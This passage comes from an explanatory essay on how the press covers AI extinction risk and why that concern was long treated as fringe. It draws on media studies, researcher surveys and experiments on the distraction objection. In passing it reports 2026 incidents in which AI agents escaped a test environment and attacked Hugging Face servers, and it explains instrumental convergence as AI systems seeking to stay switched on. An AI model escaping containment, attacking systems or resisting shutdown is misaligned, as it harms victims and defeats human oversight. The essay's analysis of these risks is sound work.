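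There is therefore good evidence for the complaint about whom reporters quoted before ChatGPT, but less for the complaint about their tone. The choice of sources matters for coverage of catastrophic risk because company spokesmen were unlikely to raise the subject unprompted, at least before 2023.

### The complaint that extinction gets too much room

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, makes the second complaint. She describes an "AI panic" in which journalists draw attention away from harms that are already happening by giving prominence to claims about extinction, and say too little about who promotes those claims.

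If the news media panicked about AI, they probably did so around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles published within six months before or after the release by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. They used software that recognises the kind of situation a word describes. "Warn", for example, implies that somebody is giving a warning. Linguists also call these situations frames, though they are much narrower than the angle of a whole article.

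Warnings' share of the language about AI tripled after the release. The researchers also had two people read 200 sentences about danger from before the release and 200 from after it. By one reader's count, the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64%, and by the other's from 31% to 67.5%.

Most of the increase came from specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. But broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30% of the danger sentences. This supports part of Weiss-Blatt's complaint, because a reader who learns only that AI is "risky" can't tell whether that means a fake email or the end of the world.

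There is less evidence that talk about extinction surged. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9%. The number of these articles rose from 15 to 100 only because there was so much more news about AI. This measure is imperfect, since an article can discuss extinction without using the term. The sample also ended on 31 May 2023, one day after leading researchers published their one-sentence statement on extinction, so it missed nearly all coverage of the statement.

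The figures also help to separate agenda-setting from framing. The sample contains an average of 132 articles a month from before the release, of which 37.7% used some language of danger, and 842 a month from after it, of which 44.8% did. That is an increase from about 50 such articles a month to 377. If the share had stayed the same, the extra coverage alone would have produced

842 × 37.7% ≈ 317

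articles a month. So more than four-fifths of the increase came from editors running more stories about AI, and the rest from a change in how reporters wrote them. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so the real growth in coverage could have been smaller.

The complaint is weak as a claim about quantity, at least for the articles in these samples, and the 27-country count supports the same conclusion. But all these studies give a front-page story and a paragraph on page 30 equal weight. Extinction may have received few articles but many of the largest headlines, which would be enough to give regular readers the impression Weiss-Blatt describes.

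The complaint about quality is stronger, and the problem began long before ChatGPT. Chuan and colleagues rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Job losses, privacy and misuse scored high, while threats to human existence and machines running out of control scored low. Vague warnings give sceptics no claim to test and worried readers no precaution to demand.

None of these studies tested whether reporters disclose the interests of people who warn about AI. Researchers could adapt Vicsek and colleagues' method to record whether the person giving a warning sells AI, campaigns against it, or takes money from someone who does either. Anthropic's executives, for example, benefit when customers think they are more careful than their competitors. Such an interest does not make a warning false, but readers should know about it, just as they should know that Jensen Huang,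 who dismisses the fears, runs a company that sells AI chips.

### How both complaints can be true

A news report can both rely on a company source and be alarming, for example when it quotes a chief executive saying that his own technology might kill everyone. Such reports probably became more common after ChatGPT's release. In Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, the share of language about AI that referred to company bosses, politicians and other leaders rose by about 70% from the first six months to the second, while warnings tripled.

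Frightening coverage can also help companies if it makes AI seem unstoppable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They concluded that reporters portrayed AI's future as a dramatic struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens, rather than simply hyping it. Reporters often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. All three newspapers made AI's arrival seem unavoidable but left open where it would lead.

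Magalhães thinks that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. His argument is persuasive on the question of whether to build a system at all. If a story assumes that somebody will build superintelligence, readers can only ask who should build it and how, and a developer has a ready answer to that. But the comparison with nuclear weapons can also weaken the impression that AI is inevitable, because governments have limited weapons tests and inspected reactors, and a reporter who follows the comparison through will end up writing about treaties.

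### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team as the 27-country count, also compares outlets by politics. It applies a similar method to free English-language articles from six countries over the same period. The political comparison covers only the United States, using 7,893 articles from 69 outlets whose bias a fact-checking website had rated.

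Right-leaning outlets gave more attention than left-leaning ones to misuse (43.1% of their articles against 36.2%) and to discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). The two sides often meant different dangers. On the right, misuse could mean officials making AI "woke", and discrimination could mean chatbots favouring leftists. Left-leaning outlets worried about extremist propaganda and about lenders' software rejecting black applicants. Neither side used "misuse" mainly for biological weapons, the misuse AI developers tend to worry about.

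The difference in AI safety coverage matters more for catastrophic risk. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that was too weak or unreliable, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily. The researchers give examples of this pattern but do not count how often it occurs, and only about 460 of the articles came from outlets rated as right-leaning, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

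By October 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans, according to the ABC poll. If these frames had shaped opinion directly, Republicans should have become the more worried party. Right-leaning outlets may have changed their coverage after 2024, or their readers may have followed President Trump's lead. Either way, the extinction frame does not seem permanently tied to one party.

### Why newsrooms produce this coverage

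A handful of journalists dominated the coverage in Nguyen and Hekman's sample, which included 1,098 authors. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote nearly 200 articles for *Wired* and *The New York Times*. An experienced specialist is more likely to notice when a company redefines a safety threshold, and probably has sources who will explain why. But when a few people write so much of the coverage, their interests determine much of what the public hears. When a story suddenly gets big, editors also have to assign general reporters, who have little time to learn the subject and so depend more on quotations.

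Reporters usually need a recent event to write about. Chuan and colleagues found that 61.2% of articles centred on a particular event or example, such as a company's press conference, while 26.8% discussed AI in a broader context. Articles about threats were more likely to take the broader approach, and it is harder to persuade an editor to run such articles on a busy day.

Companies can create news events whenever they like. In ten days of November 2026, four developers launched new models. Campaigners warning about a risk that has not yet caused a disaster have to create their own events, for example with an open letter or a public resignation. This helps to explain why attention to extinction risk comes in bursts. It may also explain some of the vagueness in the coverage, because a one-sentence statement with famous signatures makes a good headline but gives a reporter very little to explain.

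Journalists try to be fair by quoting both sides, but this creates a false balance that misleads readers when the evidence strongly favours one side. The usual remedy is to report what most experts have concluded, which works badly for extinction because experts disagree enormously and have no past cases to settle the matter. A report that quotes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% alongside Huang's dismissal isn't necessarily unbalanced, but readers learn only that the two men disagree. Journalists would help readers more by asking each man what he expects to happen in the next two years and what would change his mind.

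False balance is easier to avoid on narrower questions. For example, a reporter who has the documents can state as fact whether OpenAI's staff knew in May 2026 that agents had escaped from a test environment, without adding an opposing view.

Reporters depend on AI developers for access. The developers control most of the information about their models, and they decide who tries the models early and who interviews the chief executive. A reporter who annoys a company can lose this access to a rival reporter. The content analyses can't show how often fear of that loss softens an article, though it would explain the warm tone of articles that quote only people with a stake in AI.

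When reporters quote only people with a stake in the product, they can compensate with their own criticism. Among such articles, 38% of those in *The New York Times* emphasised the costs, compared with 7% of those in *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters can also quote former employees, who no longer need the company's goodwill. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 56% of the articles that quoted former employees were mainly about costs, compared with 30% of those that quoted people then working in business. Only 32 articles quoted a former employee, and eight quoted an activist.

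### The incidents of 2026

None of these samples includes articles from after October 2024, so they can't show how the press framed the break-ins and pauses of 2026. Individual headlines show that the old frames were still in use. City AM presented the warnings about Anthropic as a problem for the company's stock market launch. Freedom Bunker called Amodei's plan "Skynet With A Press Office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Nolan's report on the pauses referred to "rogue agent hacks", which implies that the AI was the cause, while Sabin's headline, "OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out", implies that the company was.

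The incidents removed one obstacle to covering catastrophic risk, because reporters now had events with dates, victims and documents. A story about 41 Hugging Face servers can be far more specific than one about a threat to civilisation. It also leads to the questions in the public-safety frame, such as who raised the alarm on 27 June and why the test continued.

Access remained a problem, because for much of the summer journalists couldn't report what the companies hadn't disclosed. Persistent reporting can help, as in Google's case, which came out after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

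Researchers could assess the press coverage by checking every article about the five cases for three facts: when the developer found out, when the victims found out, and who had approved the test. A dramatic article would still pass if it included them. If most articles left these facts out, the public heard a lot about AI danger in 2026 without learning much about who was responsible for it.

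## Why the concern was long treated as fringe

In surveys going back to 2016, the typical AI researcher gave about a one in twenty chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The idea still had fringe status, meaning that a respectable person could dismiss it without examining it and lose nothing. For years, an editor could pass over a story about AI and extinction on the grounds that serious people did not believe in it.

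### How a view becomes fringe

Whether a view is fringe depends on how people treat it, not on whether it is true or how many people hold it. A physicist who doubts that dark matter exists is in a minority, but her view isn't fringe, because her colleagues read her papers and argue with them. Continental drift, which turned out to be true, was fringe among American geologists for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912.

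The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice without losing standing. Joseph Overton, who worked at a Michigan think tank, developed the idea in the 1990s to describe which policies a politician could safely support. New evidence can move the window, and so can a respected person who speaks first.

Nobody has time to examine every strange claim, so people judge most of them by how they sound, who makes them, what those people stand to gain and which other issues would lose attention. Talk of extinction from AI sounded like a film plot, came from an odd community, seemed to help AI companies sell their products, and threatened to draw attention away from harms that were already happening.

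Dismissing strange claims at a glance is sensible, because most of them are wrong. But it can keep a view on the fringe after it deserves a hearing, since experts rarely write papers about claims they dismiss this way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any academic work that rigorously set out the case against worrying about extinction. Critics mostly made that case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, so he is not a neutral judge of the critics. But the gap the paper describes is what one would expect if people were dismissing the idea without examining it.

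Some people who believed AI might overpower humanity accepted that they looked strange. In early 2023 *The Overton Window widens* tried to reassure those who were nervous about voicing this belief in public. It listed articles in *The New York Times*, *Time* and other mainstream outlets, and warnings from famous people, as proof that the belief was less weird than they feared.

### Science fiction, and too far away

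In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison was a project to move the human race to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe there.

Ng's view that advanced AI was far off had some support among AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked them in four surveys when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, gives the later dates for a 50% chance as 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

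The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If the 2016 forecast had held, the wait would have fallen only to 37. Researchers kept finding that AI was moving faster than they had expected, and most of the correction came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

In the same 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines could take over every occupation. Their answer was 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. A defender of Ng could cite that later date, but nobody has a good explanation for so large a gap. It suggests that researchers don't have firm dates in mind, so "too far away" was never a safe assumption either. Even 2061 was within the expected lifetime of a child born the year Ng made his joke, and nobody knew how long it would take to make such machines safe.

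The concern's resemblance to science fiction is even weaker evidence against it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which had no bearing on whether they would work. But fiction did affect how people understood the argument. Machines in films are usually conscious and hate people, while the argument for loss of control requires only a capable system that has a badly specified goal and then resists attempts to change it. Researchers who found the films ridiculous could easily think they had refuted the argument.

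One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. The warning is fair, but vividness can also make people take a story less seriously, because listeners who have seen *The Terminator* may dismiss the argument before they hear it.

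### An odd community

Two overlapping movements did much of the early work on AI and extinction. The rationalists gathered around the website LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to teach clearer reasoning, and many of them shared his fear of superintelligence. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and some concluded that this meant preventing human extinction.

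To many outsiders, the people worried about AI looked like a sect. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that traced the worry to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Critics told the newspaper that the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Effective altruism had also just suffered a scandal unrelated to AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, had been one of the movement's largest donors.

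The mockery has a reasonable argument behind it. A close-knit group can reward its members for alarming conclusions, and its thought experiments are hard for anyone else to test. These are reasons to check the group's claims more carefully than usual rather than dismiss them unchecked.

Researchers outside these movements shared the worry. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, separated out the researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Effective altruists with a special interest in AI are unlikely to describe themselves that way. In 2023 this group's median estimate for extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for everyone else. Their answers are poor forecasts, though, because they had thought so little about the subject.

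Once Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the concern, critics could not easily dismiss it as coming from people who had never trained a model. Both had built their reputations on making neural networks work.

### Marketing, or a bid for protective rules

Other critics asked what the powerful people spreading the warnings had to gain. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it extremely powerful, which may attract investors. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 argued that doomsday talk suited the technology companies' agenda. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential and then began warning about it. That October, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather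 not compete with open-source AI.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that the warnings had increased investment and found none. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings, since people worry more about a technology that suddenly works.

The timing also counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing. I. J. Good had no product to sell in 1965. In early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He can't have been advertising a model that did not exist, though a cynic could say he was preparing the ground for a new company.

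When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but that he had heard the same people express fear privately, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." If the warnings were marketing, executives would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. His account is the best evidence available on this point, though it comes from one man who had fallen out with his employers.

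Costly decisions are another test of whether AI companies' safety concerns are sincere. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of safety questions, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on a poll by the magazine of that name. Giving up a year's access to public investors would be expensive if the aim were only publicity. But Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model that November, so companies may sometimes recover the cost of visible caution.

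The charge that AI companies warn of danger to win rules that favour them is stronger than the charge that they do it to create hype. A licence that costs millions of dollars would hurt a start-up more than OpenAI, whatever OpenAI's motives. Economists call the supporters of such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", after the bans on Sunday alcohol sales that Baptists backed to promote sobriety and bootleggers backed to gain customers. A legislator should therefore look closely at who can afford to comply with an AI law, but a company's gain from the law doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary.

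Commercial interest can also lead a company to dismiss the danger. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that speculative predictions might crowd out more immediate challenges. At the time, Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have stopped it from releasing.

### A distraction from present harms

Clegg's complaint was one version of the objection that most divided people who worry about AI. Gebru called the talk of existential threats a diversion. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks the extinction scenario very unlikely, said such talk takes the focus away from what matters now. In Britain, a House of Lords committee said in 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it conceded it could not rule out a catastrophe.

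*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the Lords' view and adds, as a point about fairness, that wealthy people in rich countries are free to worry about the future of the species, while people in Kenya have already lived through waves of political disinformation. The paper objects to ranking existential risk first but does not dismiss it.

The objection depends on concern being limited, so that more concern about extinction leaves less for biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

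Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

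As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | P value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
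| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about

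69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

false alarms.

Only the fifth row supports the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but after correction the result just missed statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Overall, the extinction headlines were at least as likely to increase concern about immediate harms as to reduce it. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

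This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It is much weaker evidence about parliaments, newspapers and charitable foundations, which have fixed calendars and budgets and so can't attend to two problems as easily as a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites other researchers who think influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage.

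Five kinds of evidence from 2023, when the extinction debate first became prominent, say something about institutions.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources, called the order quite comprehensive. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits this criticism better, because three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said this was because other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

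Google searches for prominent critics of AI's present-day harms mostly held steady or rose while the risk of extinction was in the news, though interest in copyright may have fallen.

**Followers.** The same critics gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.

In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year.

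Environmentalism is only an analogy, but concern about a distant danger did not obviously displace concern about a present one there. Rich countries began to take climate change seriously after they had reduced their air pollution, and poor countries still worry about theirs.

None of this is conclusive. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing in 2023, so attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations can also take longer than a few months to change their priorities. But the critics predicted that their work would lose attention and funding, and there was little sign of that in the first year.

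Others deny that the two concerns compete. Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes some of these connections. For example, AI that spreads misinformation could leave a society less able to respond to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. Someone trying to prevent extinction would then have good reason to work on misinformation too.

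Much of the disagreement was about the size of the risk. People who put the chance of extinction near zero will think any time spent on it is wasted, while those who put it at 10% will think it deserves far more.

### What AI researchers said when asked

Surveys of thousands of AI researchers by AI Impacts suggest that more than a few share the concern. In the general version of its question, AI Impacts asks how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in October 2023. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

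"Disempowerment" in the survey question means that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future, so a researcher who answers 10% isn't necessarily predicting a 10% chance that everyone dies. Small changes to the question also change the answer. AI Impacts gives randomly chosen groups different versions, and in 2023 the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, but 10% when the question specified "human inability to control" AI as the cause. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the figures are uncertain by at least a factor of two.

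The AI Impacts surveys are most often criticised for their low response rates. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and 10% did in the following survey. People who already fear AI might be more willing to answer, and some of them would recognise the organisers, who have links to the AI safety community. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics also connected the survey to effective altruism's preoccupation with speculative scenarios.

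AI Impacts takes several precautions against bias that would raise its surveys' estimates of risk. The invitation describes the subject as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk, and it pays participants, which attracts people who don't care about the topic. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Bias could also lower the estimates. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk and were less likely to reply, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

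An audience that really was self-selected gave very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%.

A worst-case calculation is also useful. Portfolio reports that 51% of 1,489 researchers in the 2024 survey gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, which is about 760 people. Suppose that every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero. The 760 would still make up

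760 ÷ 19,874 ≈ 4%

of everyone AI Impacts contacted. On that extreme assumption the worried researchers are a small minority, but they are people who had published at the field's leading conferences or in a leading journal, and their colleagues had no obvious reason to treat them as cranks.

The survey gives less support to the claim that researchers worry mainly about extinction. In 2024, 83% thought that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because researchers can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern. Researchers were also divided when AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make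 them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

People who study AI risk professionally are more alarmed, as one would expect. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless developers added more safeguards. Nearly all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane can reach the financial threshold.

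### Why researchers disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether sceptical researchers had considered the arguments and rejected them, or had never encountered them. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern.

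Another 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, so Ng's objection was still popular among researchers about a decade after he made it.

Many participants did not know the basic vocabulary. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. By comparison, everyone knew what a machine-learning algorithm was.

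Respondents who knew more about AI safety research tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from ignorance of the research. He describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent that people might fail to control.

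His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Part of this link may come from the AI safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample and had mostly taken part in the same safety fellowship. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about it.

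Field tested cause and effect better by randomly assigning participants one of four short readings, including a passage by Russell on alignment and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. The readings hardly changed anyone's mind, which suggests that a few pages of argument do not close the gap. But only 87 people were left by that stage, so he could have missed a modest effect.

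Most of the researchers in Field's sample could not have explained instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind the fear of losing control of AI. That unfamiliarity is still what one would expect if the concern was fringe, whereas a geneticist who rejects a rival theory of inheritance can usually explain what it says.

### The letters of 2023

The range of acceptable opinion shifted quickly that spring. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, whose signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A week later Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international limit. In early May Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, mainly so he could speak freely.

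The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* on 30 May. Its single sentence put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement openly describes the social problem it was meant to solve: people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

The pause letter called for a six-month halt, so anyone who disliked that idea had a reason not to sign. The statement asked for nothing specific, so people who disagreed about almost every policy could sign it. Hinton and Bengio did, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. After that, a journalist or minister could mention extinction and cite some of the most eminent people in the field. But the statement also committed its signatories to no particular action, and the companies whose leaders had signed kept building AI.

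### The backlash of 2024 and 2025

The concern's new standing did not last. Amodei partly blames the movement's advocates, who he says used language resembling religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this polarised the subject culturally and so led to gridlock.

Yudkowsky's article fits the description, and its mention of air strikes gave any politician who wanted to avoid the subject an excellent excuse. But Amodei has reasons to prefer this explanation. It blames activists who wanted to stop companies like his, and it leaves out the companies' own lobbying and the money that governments hoped to make from AI. The warnings were also easier to ignore because no catastrophe had happened by 2024, though few of the people giving them had predicted one so soon.

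The polarisation he describes was clearer among politicians than among voters, since most supporters of both American parties were uneasy about AI both before and after the backlash. Policymakers lost interest while researchers became more worried. The researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled between October 2023 and December 2024, and the share who preferred a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. The officials who moved on from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025 did so despite this growing concern among experts.

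This is the clearest sign that the idea's reputation did not reflect its support among experts. The latest survey also did little to correct the impression that the concern was fringe, because AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026.

### The endorsements of 2026

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may have seen evidence that outsiders had not, or they may have been unduly influenced by colleagues who expected such growth.

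After Coxon resigned in September 2026, senior people backed him. Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed a slower pace within days, The Blaze reported.

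Some other estimates were far higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists one of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and one of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. These aren't comparable with Hinton's figure, because Irving gave no time limit in the statement Klainerman cites and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

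By October, few researchers still dismissed the concern outright, at least in one small poll. The trade publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research whether an AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and only 7.8% not at all plausible. Nearly half of the respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

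An idea can also become respectable faster than evidence for it accumulates. The attack on Hugging Face was new information about what AI agents might do, but Hinton's 10% was not, and many people who accepted it in September had examined the argument no more than the people who used to laugh at it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models, asked AI Impacts' question, gave a median answer of 10.0% and differed from one another far less than human experts do. Because the models learned from human writing, their answers are not 241 independent opinions, and their agreement probably shows how conventional the figure has become.

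## Why people who are worried say little

About a third of Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026 that they took the danger of extinction from AI very seriously, yet few seem to have voted because of it. Stigma explains part of this, but it had faded by then. Psychologists and political scientists offer other explanations, but most come from research on subjects such as student drinking or climate change, and researchers have tested few of them on worry about AI.

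### Thinking that everyone else is calm

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that the others don't share it. Suppose ten people at a dinner all find AI frightening, but each keeps quiet because the other nine look relaxed. Each person's silence then reassures the others that there is nothing to worry about.

The classic demonstration is a set of surveys that the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. They asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking alcohol on campus, and how comfortable they thought other students were. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises three of the studies, with 468 students in total. Students consistently thought others were more comfortable than they were, and this mistake went along with less willingness to act and a stronger feeling of not belonging.

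The same thing happens with political opinions. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that people guessed that only 37% to 43% did.

*The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024), which models groups whose members imitate each other, notes that pluralistic ignorance is impossible when people can readily see what others feel. A well-publicised poll should therefore help, but a worried engineer may not learn much from national figures about how her own colleagues feel.

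To find out whether Americans make this mistake about AI, a pollster would have to ask both how worried they are and how worried they think other people are. The 2026 figures on extinction cover only people's own worry, so pluralistic ignorance is a plausible but unproven explanation for why worried people say little about AI.

Some anecdotes fit this explanation, such as Jacob Coxon's account of executives who hid their fear in public. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest remark they made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that self-improving AI might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

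Soares believes that advocates often soften their message for officials who are already more worried than the advocates sound. His evidence is a handful of private conversations, most of which he can't describe in detail, and he was promoting a book about extinction at the time. People have also suggested to him that the officials were saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear. He says some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not endorse it in public. They may have misjudged how their colleagues would react, or been right that an endorsement would lose them votes.

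### Fear of being in the minority

In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a related explanation, which she called the spiral of silence. People constantly estimate which opinions are popular, and those who think they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid isolation. Their silence makes their opinion look even rarer, so more of them go quiet.

Suppose that 60 people in a village of 100 want AI to slow down and 40 don't. At first, 30 of the 60 say so openly, against 35 of the 40. Someone who judged by what he heard would put support for a slowdown at

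30 ÷ (30 + 35) ≈ 46%

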